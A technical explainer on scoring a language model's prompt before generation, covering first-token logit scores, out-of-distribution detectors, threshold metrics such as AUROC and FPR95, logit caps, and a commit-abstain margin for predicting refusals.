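# Stopping a language model before it answers: logit scores, out-of-distribution detectors and their thresholds

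## What can be known before the first token

A pre-generation stop is a rule that decides whether a language model may answer a prompt, after the model has processed the prompt but before it has produced any of its response. The rule consists of a *stop score*, which the system computes from the model's internal state (higher means more reason to stop), a *threshold*, and an action for scores that reach the threshold. The action can be to refuse, ask the user something, look up documents, or hand the prompt to another system. Stopping at this point is useful because language models write fluently even when they are wrong, and a bad answer is easiest to deal with before the model writes it.

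Classifiers that can decline to answer are much older than language models. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines for reading printed characters, analysed a recogniser with a reject option in 1957 and again in 1970, weighing the harm of a rejection against the harm of an error. Today's scores descend more directly from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which used the maximum softmax probability, the probability a network assigns to its top class, to detect both the network's mistakes and inputs from a different source than its training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection".

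### From the prompt to the first token

A tokenizer splits a prompt such as "What is the capital of Australia?" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector of thousands of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at each position using information from earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and position is a *hidden state*, so a prompt of N tokens in a model of L layers yields N × L hidden states. One run through the stack is a *forward pass*, and a single pass can process the whole prompt.

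The model then multiplies the top-layer hidden state at the last position by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. Out comes one unnormalised number per token, the *logit*. The logits at this position are the *first-token logits*, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where z(v) is the logit of token v and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of just three tokens and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Logits of 15, 13 and 11 give the same three percentages, because softmax keeps the differences between logits and discards their overall level.

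A decoding rule now picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model appends the token to the text and repeats the process until it produces an end marker. A pre-generation stop acts just before the first pick. By then the model has already computed the prompt's hidden states and the first-token logits, which it needs to answer the prompt, so a score can use them without another pass. Some scores, however, add a question to the prompt, which requires an extra pass.

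### What an early stop saves, and what it misses

Scoring a prompt before the model answers can save a lot of computation, because each token after the first takes another pass through the model. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) compares a score that needs only the prompt with eight that need an answer, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school maths problems. The prompt-only score took 0.3 seconds per problem, and the others took between 9.8 and 180.6. The scores were also rated on how well they separated problems the model could solve from those it couldn't, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The prompt-only score reached 66.8 and the best of the slower methods 68.5, neither of which is good. With a smaller Phi model on the same kind of problem, the prompt-only score fell to 53.9, barely above chance.

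The other saving is text that the user never sees. Chat services usually show an answer as the model produces it, so a later check may come too late. *LEMON* (2026) formalises the later kind of check: a monitor inspects the text at every step and withholds the first token it flags, by which time the user has everything before that token. Anthropic's commercial service has both kinds of refusal. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, its safety classifiers can decline a request before any output, in which case the response comes back empty, or partway through, in which case the developer should discard the partial text and still pays for it. (Anthropic does not state what signal the classifiers use, so this is an example of the timing and not of a logit score.)

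A system that stops a language model before it answers has no response to inspect. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of *abstention*, meaning any refusal to answer, bases the decision to abstain on separate functions. The function a(x) rates whether the query x has an answer, and c(x, y) rates the model's confidence in its response y. Agreement with human values is rated by h(x) for the query alone and by h(x, y) for the query and response together. Before generation, the system can use a(x) and h(x), but it has to predict c(x, y) and h(x, y) because both depend on y.

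Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, identify a limit on how well a score can predict unreliability before generation. The score with the lowest expected squared error is the expected unreliability given the available information, which at that point is only the prompt. Suppose a model with sampling turned on answers a prompt correctly in six runs out of ten. The best prompt-only score is 0.4 for every run, so no threshold can let the six correct runs through and block the four wrong ones.

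Below that ceiling, quite a lot seems to be predictable. The first-token logits usually show whether the model will decline to answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) compared a decision based on those logits, using 17 tokens that typically open a non-answer, with the response the model went on to write. The two disagreed in only 2.4% of cases, most of which were responses that began with substance and reversed course midway. There is also some signal for whether the answer will be right. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of hidden-state values, to predict success on maths and coding problems before generation. What was hard for a model differed systematically from what people find hard, and also varied with the decoding rule.

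How much a model's answers to a prompt will vary can also be partly predicted before it answers. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) trained predictors to forecast a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's average activations over an answer from its activations over the prompt, using 500,000 prompts with four sampled answers each. One predictor ranked new prompts by how much their answers would vary, with a rank correlation of 0.83 on chat prompts from the same source as the training data and 0.61 on prompts from a collection of odd model behaviour. But it overstated the variance by a factor of about 1.5 on the chat prompts and nearly 2 on the others.

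A forecast also depends on which position in the prompt the system reads. In a multiple-choice experiment, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tried to predict a model's later confidence from activations at the last token of the question, before the answer options appeared. At every layer, the prediction was worse than a constant guess. A stop avoids this particular problem if it reads the last position of the full prompt, including the options, instead of scoring the question alone.

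The main alternative is to let the model answer several times and measure how far the answers disagree. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. It groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, ten samples that all mean Canberra score 0, however they are worded, while a seven-to-three split between Canberra and Sydney scores 0.61. The method cannot run before generation, and it needs more computation with each added sample. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about clinical records, Zhu and colleagues counted an average of 430 generated tokens per question for semantic entropy, 43 for methods that use one full answer, and none for their own prompt-only predictor. On questions about news articles, semantic entropy separated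 unreliable answers from reliable ones somewhat better than that predictor (0.761 against 0.717, with 0.5 as chance). In the maths test of Chen and colleagues, it did worse than the prompt-only score, 60.0 against 66.8, and took about 500 times as long to run. Semantic entropy also misses errors that the model repeats consistently, since ten samples that all mean Sydney also score 0.

### Four different reasons to stop

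"Bad prompt" covers at least four things. The model may be about to get an ordinary question wrong, such as the birth year of an obscure politician. The question may have no answer, because it rests on a false premise or asks for something nobody knows. The input may be *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning it comes from a different source than a stated reference set. For example, a legal contract is OOD for a stopping rule tuned on trivia questions. Finally, the request may be harmful.

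Requests that are unfamiliar, requests the model can't answer well and requests it shouldn't answer only partly overlap. A contract may be unlike the reference set and still be easy for the model to summarise. A request for a convincing phishing email can be familiar, answerable and well within the model's ability, so a filter based on model confidence would probably let it through. Wen and colleagues point out more generally that answerability and agreement with human values are both hard to express in terms of model confidence.

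*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) compared how well confidence measures detect wrong answers and unanswerable questions, in five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Wagner sorted the questions into those a model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly, and those with no answer. He then trained small classifiers on two measures, the average log-probability of the generated answer and the spread of the first-token probabilities. Again with 0.5 as chance, the classifiers scored 0.64 to 0.84 at separating right answers from wrong ones, but only 0.54 to 0.67 at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. On real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rested on false premises, they scored 0.50 to 0.58. The models answered questions with false premises as fluently as sound ones. Stopping early did not cause the low scores, since the average log-probability was computed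 from the finished answer.

Wagner trained classifiers on hidden states from the prompt, and they separated answerable from unanswerable questions with scores of 0.97 to 0.99. But a classifier that used only the words of the question reached 0.87, because the two kinds of question in that benchmark come from different sources and differ in vocabulary. On the Reddit questions, where both kinds share a source and a similar vocabulary, the hidden-state classifiers scored only 0.69 to 0.73.

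A score can detect a model's mistakes well but detect unfamiliar inputs poorly. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text. Its maximum softmax probability scored 96 on the 100-point scale at detecting its labelling errors, but only 61 at distinguishing newspaper words from weblog words. They noted that the weblogs were unusually close to the training data, which is probably the most common situation for a deployed stop.

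### Measuring a stop on ten prompts

The table below uses invented data and lists ten prompts in order of stop score. The last column gives the correct action, which is "stop" if answering would be one of the four kinds of error and "answer" otherwise.

| Prompt | Stop score | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | stop |
| B | 0.85 | answer |
| C | 0.80 | stop |
| D | 0.70 | answer |
| E | 0.60 | stop |
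| F | 0.45 | answer |
| G | 0.40 | answer |
| H | 0.30 | stop |
| I | 0.20 | answer |
| J | 0.10 | answer |

A *false stop* blocks a prompt that deserved an answer, and a *missed stop* lets through one that did not. *Coverage* is the share of prompts that the system answers. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the prompts it answers. Moving the threshold trades these against each other:

| Threshold | Coverage | False stops | Missed stops | Selective risk |
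|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 of 10 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 0.90 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| 0.50 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.25 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 (0%) |

The "right decision" column depends on a definition that varies between papers. Here, stopping a legitimate question that the model would have got wrong counts as a success. Wen and colleagues start from human labels on the questions, and under their formulas the same stop counts as over-abstention. If the model answers and gets it wrong, their formula for abstention recall counts that as a failure to abstain, so both outcomes count against the system. False-stop rates from two papers are comparable only if both papers label such questions the same way.

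AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that should be stopped scores higher than a randomly chosen one that should not. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. Prompt A outscores all six answerable prompts, C outscores five, E four and H two, which makes 17 pairs out of 24, or 0.71. (The 100-point figures above are AUROCs times 100.) Because only the order counts, a score can be far off as a probability and still rank prompts well. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, it assigned its top class an average probability of 91%, but that probability still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90 because most real digits got even higher probabilities.

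FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of one class that a system gets wrong when its threshold is set to handle 95% of the other class correctly. A report needs to state which class the 95% refers to. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) accepted 95% of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar images also accepted, which its method cut from 34.7% to 4.3% in its headline result. When the system decides whether to stop a language model, these errors are missed stops. On the ten prompts, answering at least 95% of the answerable ones means answering all six, so the threshold must be above 0.85. Three of the four bad prompts then get through, and FPR95 is 75%. The opposite convention requires stopping at least 95% of the bad prompts, which here means all four. The threshold drops to 0.30 and the system blocks four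 of the six answerable prompts, so FPR95 is 67%.

The detection rate at a fixed low false-alarm rate is the share of bad prompts the system stops when it may block at most, say, 1% of good ones. With six good prompts, a 1% limit allows no false stops, so the system catches only A and the detection rate is 25%.

This last measure is often the most relevant for a service in which nearly all prompts are fine. Suppose one prompt in a hundred is bad and the rates at threshold 0.50 still hold. Out of 10,000 prompts, the system catches 75 of the 100 bad ones and blocks 3,300 of the 9,900 good ones, so about 2% of its stops are correct. AUROC is still 0.71 because it doesn't depend on how common each class is. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned about this in 2016 and reported precision-based measures alongside it. With a 1% false-alarm rate and a 25% detection rate, the system blocks 99 good prompts and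 catches 25 bad ones, so about one stop in five is correct and 75 bad prompts get an answer.

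## Scores computed from the whole set of logits

The simplest stop scores use a fixed formula to reduce the first-token logits to a single number. They need no training and almost no computation. Researchers developed most of them for image classifiers, where each logit corresponds to a category such as "beagle". The same formulas can be applied to a language model's logits, which correspond to tokens in its vocabulary, but some of the reasons for trusting them no longer hold.

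### Six formulas

In the table, z₁ is the largest logit, z₂ the second largest, and so on down to z_K. Softmax assigns the same options probabilities p₁ to p_K. Some scores measure confidence and must have their sign flipped to serve as stop scores, so the last column shows whether high or low values count towards stopping.

| Score | Formula | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | p₁ | low |
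| Maximum logit | z₁ | low |
| Top-two margin | z₁ − z₂ | low |
| Entropy | −Σ p_k log p_k | high |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(z_k) | high |
| LogitGap | z₁ minus the average of z₂ to z_K | low |

Maximum softmax probability is high when one option is much more likely than all the others combined. The margin measures only the top option's lead over the runner-up. Entropy depends on the whole distribution and peaks at log K, when all K options are equally likely.

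Maximum logit and energy skip the division that turns logits into probabilities. A logit is taken to measure the strength of the evidence for a class. A photograph of a sled dog may produce similarly high logits for "husky" and "malamute", which lowers the maximum probability but leaves the maximum logit high. Energy combines the evidence for all classes, so it gives a reason to stop only when there is little evidence for any of them. According to *TriScore* (2026), energy beats maximum softmax probability in many large image-classification settings because it preserves the scale of the logits.

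Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) proposed LogitGap in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They sorted the logits of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that familiar images tended to have a higher top logit and lower other logits than unfamiliar ones, even when the averages were similar. LogitGap measures the gap between the top logit and the others. The score can also use just the top N logits, because the logits of the least likely classes are similar for both kinds of image. They choose N using at most 100 familiar images and some artificial unfamiliar ones, made by blending image features and adding noise.

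### What softmax discards

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula for the top option gives

log p₁ = z₁ − log Σ exp(z_k).

The last term is the *log-sum-exp*, and energy is its negative. The log of the maximum probability is therefore the maximum logit plus the energy. Adding a constant c to every logit raises the maximum logit by c and lowers the energy by c. It doesn't change the softmax probabilities, margin, entropy or LogitGap, which depend only on differences between logits.

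Three invented sets of logits show how far the scores can disagree:

| Logits | Maximum probability | Maximum logit | Margin | Entropy | Energy | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 8, 8) | 0.787 | 10 | 2 | 0.67 | −10.24 | 2 |
| (4, 2, 2) | 0.787 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | −4.24 | 2 |
| (10, 9.9, 0) | 0.525 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.69 | −10.64 | 5.05 |

Subtracting 6 from each of the logits (10, 8, 8) gives (4, 2, 2). Four of the six scores are the same for both, but energy and maximum logit make (4, 2, 2) look much less familiar. The logits (10, 9.9, 0), a near tie between two strong options, have both the lowest maximum probability and the lowest energy in the table, so a stop based on probability would block this input first and one based on energy would block it last. LogitGap agrees with energy here because the third logit is far below the other two. With N set to 2, LogitGap becomes the margin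 and agrees with probability instead.

The near tie is a bad sign if the concern is that the model will pick the wrong option, but a good sign if the concern is that the input is unlike the reference set, since the input matches two options strongly.

How the scores compare on real inputs depends on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them on image classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The figures below are FPR95 in per cent, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images.

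| Network | Maximum probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.8 | 80.3 | 86.1 |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0 | 66.4 | 64.3 |
| Swin Transformer | 54.2 | 47.9 | 48.7 |

Each score does best in one comparison. Larger logits for the classes below the top one lower the energy, which makes an image look more familiar, but they also lower the maximum probability, which makes it look less familiar. Unfamiliar images raise these logits in some networks and lower them in others. In the ResNet, Shijo and colleagues found that the second-largest logit barely distinguished familiar from unfamiliar photographs, while the 190th, 350th and 900th did about as well as the largest. In another network, Eva, the 190th and 900th were useful but the 350th wasn't. For each network, they test the ranks on artificial unfamiliar images to choose which to include in their own score and what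 sign to give each. This score cut FPR95 by 6.73% relative to the maximum logit.

Some classes also get larger logits than others whatever the image shows. *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit on familiar images before computing energy, so that a logit that is usually large doesn't count as evidence that the image is familiar. In a language model, common opening words probably get larger logits in the same way, whatever the prompt is.

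Liang and colleagues prove that LogitGap accepts no more unfamiliar inputs than the softmax score if the softmax temperature, a number that divides every logit before softmax, is above 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes, the temperature must be above 1,998. At such a temperature, the probabilities are nearly equal, and the softmax score ranks inputs in almost the same order as LogitGap. The theorem therefore has little bearing on softmax at its usual temperature of 1.

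### When the classes are tokens

A language model's first-token probabilities are spread over ways to begin an answer, rather than over the possible answers as in an image classifier. Suppose a model would almost always answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but might begin with "Canberra" (40%), "The" (35%) or "It" (20%). The maximum probability is 0.40 and the entropy is high, although all three openings lead to the same answer.

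The opposite error is probably worse when the scores are used to stop a model. A model that often begins its answers with "The capital of Australia is" puts nearly all its probability on "The", and the choice between Canberra and Sydney comes five words later. The first-token scores then show high confidence whether or not the model will answer correctly. The delay is much longer in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Their first token may be a marker that opens the reasoning, or a stock word such as "Okay", and the answer may be thousands of tokens away.

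A developer can reduce the problem by asking for a bare answer, such as a single letter, so that the first token has to be part of the answer. The developer can also read only selected logits, such as those for words that begin a refusal.

The number of classes also matters. Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, according to *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* in the Gemma documentation. If one token has a logit of 10 and all the others have 0, the top token gets 99.99% of the probability when there are three options, but only 7.8% when there are 262,144. In the larger case, most of the log-sum-exp comes from the other tokens, each of which is very unlikely.

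In real models, the tail seems to be much lower than that. *How Confident Is the First Token?* (Chen, Ju and Qi, 2026) computed the average first-token entropy on classification tasks from the top 50 tokens, the top 100, the top 500 and the whole vocabulary, and the results differed by less than 0.01. The tail has little effect on entropy because each token counts in proportion to its probability. LogitGap gives every logit the same weight, so on a vocabulary it would mostly measure the distance to irrelevant tokens unless N is small.

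### Training leaves the level of the logits free

Energy is appealing as a detector of unfamiliar inputs because it is linked to probability. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) states that, in an appropriately trained network, energy corresponds to the negative log-evidence of the input, which is roughly how improbable the input is under the network. Without such training, energy may still correspond to some form of likelihood in certain cases. Ordinary next-token training does not guarantee either correspondence.

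The reason lies in the training loss. If the correct next token is y, the loss is

−log p(y) = log Σ exp(z_k) − z(y).

Add a constant to every logit and both terms rise by the same amount, so the loss doesn't change. Training rewards the right differences between logits and is indifferent to their overall level. The log-sum-exp could still carry information about familiarity, because the layers that produce the logits respond to the prompt, but nothing in the loss asks for it. (A language model does assign a probability to the prompt itself, through its predictions for each prompt token. That is a different calculation from the energy of the first-token logits.)

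*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) compares models in the style of Gemma 3 1B with and without a cap on their final logits. Under one of the optimisers, the two versions reached almost the same validation loss (2.728 without the cap and 2.720 with it), but the largest log-sum-exp was 127.5 without the cap and 32.9 with it. Under AdamW, a common optimiser, the logits also grew markedly late in training when there was no cap. An energy threshold might therefore stop working after further training that leaves the model's answers much the same.

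Some developers constrain the level of the logits with an auxiliary penalty called *z-loss*, which adds λ(log Σ exp(z_k))² to the training loss. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, used λ = 0.0001. The logits (10, 8, 8) and (4, 2, 2) give the same probabilities, but their penalties with this λ are 0.0105 and 0.0018. Shifting either set until its log-sum-exp is zero removes the penalty. If training achieves this on every familiar prompt, energy is zero on those prompts and the maximum logit equals the log of the maximum probability. Energy might still move away from zero in either direction on unfamiliar prompts, so a stopping rule would need both an upper and a lower threshold.

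*Soft-capping* squeezes each logit into a fixed range. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 2 replaces a raw logit z with 30 tanh(z/30), which keeps every logit between −30 and 30. Small logits hardly change, but raw logits of 60 and 90 become 28.9 and 29.9. If the size of the largest logits indicates how familiar a prompt is, the cap removes most of that information. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small open model, focused on mathematics, that uses 23σ((z + 5)/7.5), where σ is the sigmoid function, so the model's logits lie between 0 and 23. The stated purpose of this cap is to make training more stable.

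The same raw logits then have different energies in different models. Raw logits of (10, 8, 8) have an energy of −10.24 with no cap, −9.92 with Gemma 2's cap and −20.94 with Limite's. The caps also change the probabilities, but each model learns its raw logits with its cap in place, so its probabilities are still the ones it was trained to produce.

The cap varies even within one model family. Gemma 2 has one, the Gemma documentation lists none for Gemma 3 4B, and Gemma 4 models ship with a cap of 30 again. Users can look up a cap in a model's configuration, but z-loss acts only during training and isn't recorded there, so outsiders know about it only if the developer reports it.

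Many current language models rescale the final hidden state before computing the logits, usually with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) become identical and so produce identical logits. Only the direction of the hidden state can therefore affect the energy in these models. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes RMSNorm before and after the model's layers, and Limite 1B uses it as well. Many image classifiers don't normalise at the end, so an unfamiliar image that produces weak activations also gets small logits and high energy.

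There is no agreement on whether large or small logits indicate an unreliable answer. In Logit Magnitude, which belongs with the trained predictors, large logits count as a sign of unreliability.

### How well the scores predict errors

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) is the broadest test of maximum probability on language models, though it is now dated. It tested 15 chat models, from Falcon 7B to GPT-4o, on multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, with two wordings of each prompt, for a total of 642,210 prompts. The prompts asked for only a letter, and the scores came from the first answer letter in the response. Since 87% of responses opened with the letter, this is close to a first-token score.

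The probabilities were far too high. Most of the models assigned their answers probabilities above 0.95 even in groups of questions where they were right only 60% of the time. If the probabilities were calibrated, a system could keep its error rate at or below 5% by answering only when the maximum probability was above 0.95. With these models, that rule would have let through far more errors than intended.

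Maximum probability was more useful for ranking answers. Averaged over benchmarks and wordings, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.53 for Falcon 7B and 0.84 for GPT-4o. More accurate models tended to have higher AUROCs (a correlation of 0.81), but they weren't better calibrated. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, AUROCs were much lower than on the other benchmarks, although accuracy was similar.

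Plaut and colleagues then used the score to decide when a model should abstain. They chose each model's threshold using 20 labelled questions and gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −2 for a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 2.5 to 27.9 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4o from 59.9 to 61.4. The weaker model gained much more because it had more errors to avoid. They warn against expecting the same gains on realistic queries, where several answers may be acceptable and low probability doesn't always indicate a problem.

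In the same results, 10 of the 13 open models had a higher AUROC with maximum probability than with maximum logit. The difference was largest for Llama 3.1 70B, at 0.83 against 0.67. By the identity above, the maximum logit is the log of the maximum probability plus the log-sum-exp, which reflects the overall level of the logits. Adding the log-sum-exp therefore made the prediction worse for these 10 models, as one would expect if it is mostly noise for this purpose. Maximum logit had the higher AUROC for Mixtral, SOLAR and Yi 34B, by almost 0.06 for SOLAR.

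In *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026) make almost the same comparison on a different task. They gave seven open models the background and research question of each of 1,323 scientific papers. The models scored each paper's real hypothesis and 15 wrong ones, either by the average log-probability of the hypothesis's tokens or by their average raw logit. The two scores differ only by the log-sum-exp. Neither is a pre-generation score, since the models read finished hypotheses, but comparing them shows what the level of the logits contributes.

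With Llama 3.2 1B, the real hypothesis scored higher than a wrong one in 68.8% of pairs by log-probability and in 82.2% by raw logit. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B also did better with raw logits, while the other four models did worse. Gemma 2 2B fell from 73.2% to 45.8%, a little below chance. All seven models ranked the real hypothesis first for 167 papers by log-probability, but for only 3 by raw logit.

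Rajwal and colleagues conjecture that soft-capping explains Gemma 2's collapse. They add that Gemma 4 12B, which did better at 63.7%, doesn't use the same cap. That claim is probably mistaken, since other Gemma 4 models have a cap of 30. If so, two models with the same cap had quite different results, which weakens the explanation, though capping may still contribute.

*The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence on entropy for questions that need a short free-form answer. Gabriel and Wang tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia benchmarks, PopQA and TriviaQA. Their score is 1 − H/log 100, where H is the entropy of the top 100 tokens. It is 1 when a single token has all the probability, 0 when the 100 are equally likely, and 0.85 when two tokens split the probability evenly. They compared it with *semantic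 agreement*, which draws ten more answers and measures how many mean the same as the original. A larger Qwen model judged which answers were correct.

| Score | Mean AUROC | Full answers generated |
|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy | 0.820 | 1 |
| Semantic agreement | 0.793 | 11 |
| Model's stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.700 | 1 |

The lead over semantic agreement was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and benchmark, so Gabriel and Wang say that their score matches semantic agreement. Combining the two scores added just 0.021 on average, so the extra samples provided little information beyond what was available at one token. Results were better on PopQA (0.875) than on TriviaQA (0.764).

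Gabriel and Wang use "first token" to mean the first one with content, after any whitespace, punctuation and set phrases such as "Answer:". When there is nothing to skip, the score is available before generation. Otherwise the model has to start writing, and the system has to hold back what it writes. Gabriel and Wang point out that the score does not catch false answers that the model gives with high confidence. They do not test long answers or larger models.

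Classification tasks avoid the problem of stock openings, because the first token normally identifies the label. Chen, Ju and Qi tested first-token entropy on six such tasks with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The AUROC for separating right from wrong labels ranged from 0.91 on Reuters news topics to 0.52, barely better than guessing, on five-level movie-review sentiment. They also tried multiplying the entropy by (1 − q)², where q is how common the predicted label is in the sample data, so that a rare label gets a higher uncertainty score than a common one with the same entropy. They estimate that this improves AUROC by 1.26% overall, much less than the differences between tasks.

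### What an outside developer can compute

A company that runs its own model has all the logits, but developers who use someone else's model through a commercial interface get only what the interface returns. In early 2025, Plaut and colleagues could get probabilities but not logits for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface, and could get neither for the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Rajwal and colleagues report that they could not get token logits for GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service.

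A developer who has only log-probabilities can compute or approximate four of the six scores. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, so the developer can compute the margin exactly, and LogitGap too if N is no larger than the number of tokens the interface lists. The list also gives the maximum probability and an approximate entropy. The developer cannot compute energy or maximum logit, because softmax removes the constant they depend on. If the interface returns log-probabilities only with generated text, the developer has to request at least one token and discard it if the score crosses the stopping threshold.

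## Scores read from chosen tokens

Swapping the logits of "Canberra" and "Unfortunately" doesn't change the entropy or energy, although a response that opens with "Unfortunately" probably won't contain an answer. To use this information, a developer can pick tokens whose meaning is clear and compare only their logits. If the score is the difference between two logits, it doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits, which training doesn't determine.

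### Answers against non-answers

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, published in September 2026, splits the vocabulary into two sets. Set A holds 17 tokens that typically open a non-answer, such as "I", "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "Cannot". Set C holds all the others. The *commit-abstain margin* is the highest logit in C minus the highest logit in A:

Δ(x) = max z(c) − max z(a), with c in C and a in A.

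A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering, so the stop score is the negative of the margin. Suppose a user asks who will win the 2050 World Cup, and the largest logits are 14 for "The", 13 for "I", 12 for "Brazil" and 11 for "Unfortunately". The margin is 14 − 13 = 1, which makes the leading answer opening about 2.7 times as probable as the leading non-answer opening. Only the highest logit in each set counts, so the many unlikely tokens in C have no effect. But the margin is higher when a model spreads its non-answer probability over "I", "Unfortunately" and "Unknown" than when it puts the same total on a single word.

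To build set A, the researchers ran ten models on 1,000 unanswerable questions that they used for nothing else. They collected the first token of each response that matched a standard pattern of declining, and pooled the results. Two crowd workers then saw each token with the ten tokens that followed it and judged whether it opened a non-answer, agreeing 98.3% of the time. The researchers left out "The" and "Based" because these can open an answer as well as a non-answer such as "Based on the passage, this cannot be determined". They kept "I", although a model could also use it to open an answer, such as "I think it was Canberra".

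The ten models have 3 to 14 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The researchers tested them on three benchmarks with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. KUQ's unanswerable questions, such as unsolved problems, have no known answer. SQuAD 2.0's questions are about a passage that may not contain the answer. MuSiQue requires the model to combine facts from several documents, and its unanswerable questions lack one of the documents needed.

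Across the 30 model-benchmark pairs, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811. The AUROC ranged from 0.640 for Llama 3B on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.913 for Qwen 9B on MuSiQue.

Under greedy decoding, the margin is negative exactly when the response will start with one of the 17 tokens, which makes the 97.6% agreement between the margin's sign and the model's subsequent behavior less impressive. A stop with its threshold at zero would mostly block prompts that the model was going to decline anyway, so it would save a little computation and change few outcomes.

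Zero is also a poor threshold. On average, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin on the answering side, which makes them missed stops, and about 29% of the answerable ones fell on the abstaining side. The averages hide very different behaviour:

| Model and benchmark | AUROC | Missed stops at zero | False stops at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MuSiQue | 0.875 | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Ministral 14B, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.862 | 51.8% | 4.6% |
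| Gemma 12B, KUQ | 0.906 | 27.4% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3B, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.640 | 50.8% | 32.4% |

In the first two rows, the margin ranks questions similarly well, but a threshold of zero works poorly in both. It blocks three quarters of the good questions for Llama on MuSiQue, where the threshold needs to be below zero. It lets through half of the bad questions for Ministral on SQuAD, where the threshold needs to be above zero.

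These results concern questions that have no answer. The researchers did not test whether the margin also predicts wrong answers to ordinary questions. There is little reason to expect it to, since a model that is confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia is unlikely to begin its answer with "Unfortunately".

### Where the margin comes from

Why does a model that separates the two kinds of question fairly well still answer so many that it shouldn't? The researchers looked for the parts of the model responsible. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which move information between positions, and an *MLP*, a small network that processes each position separately. Every one of these components adds its output to the hidden state, so the final hidden state is a running total. If one treats the final normalisation as a fixed scaling for each prompt, the margin is a sum as well:

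Δ(x) = κ(x) + Σ v_k(x),

where v_k(x) is the contribution of component k, and κ(x) collects the terms that belong to no component.

The researchers picked the 72 to 87 most promising components in each model and gave each one a gate, a multiplier between 0 and 1. They first tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then tuned the gates twice more, once with added pressure to open and once with added pressure to shut. Components whose gates stay open despite the pressure to shut are classed as *commitment-promoting*, and those whose gates stay shut despite the pressure to open are classed as *abstention-promoting*. The gates of irrelevant components open or shut with the pressure. The commitment-promoting and abstention-promoting components together form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

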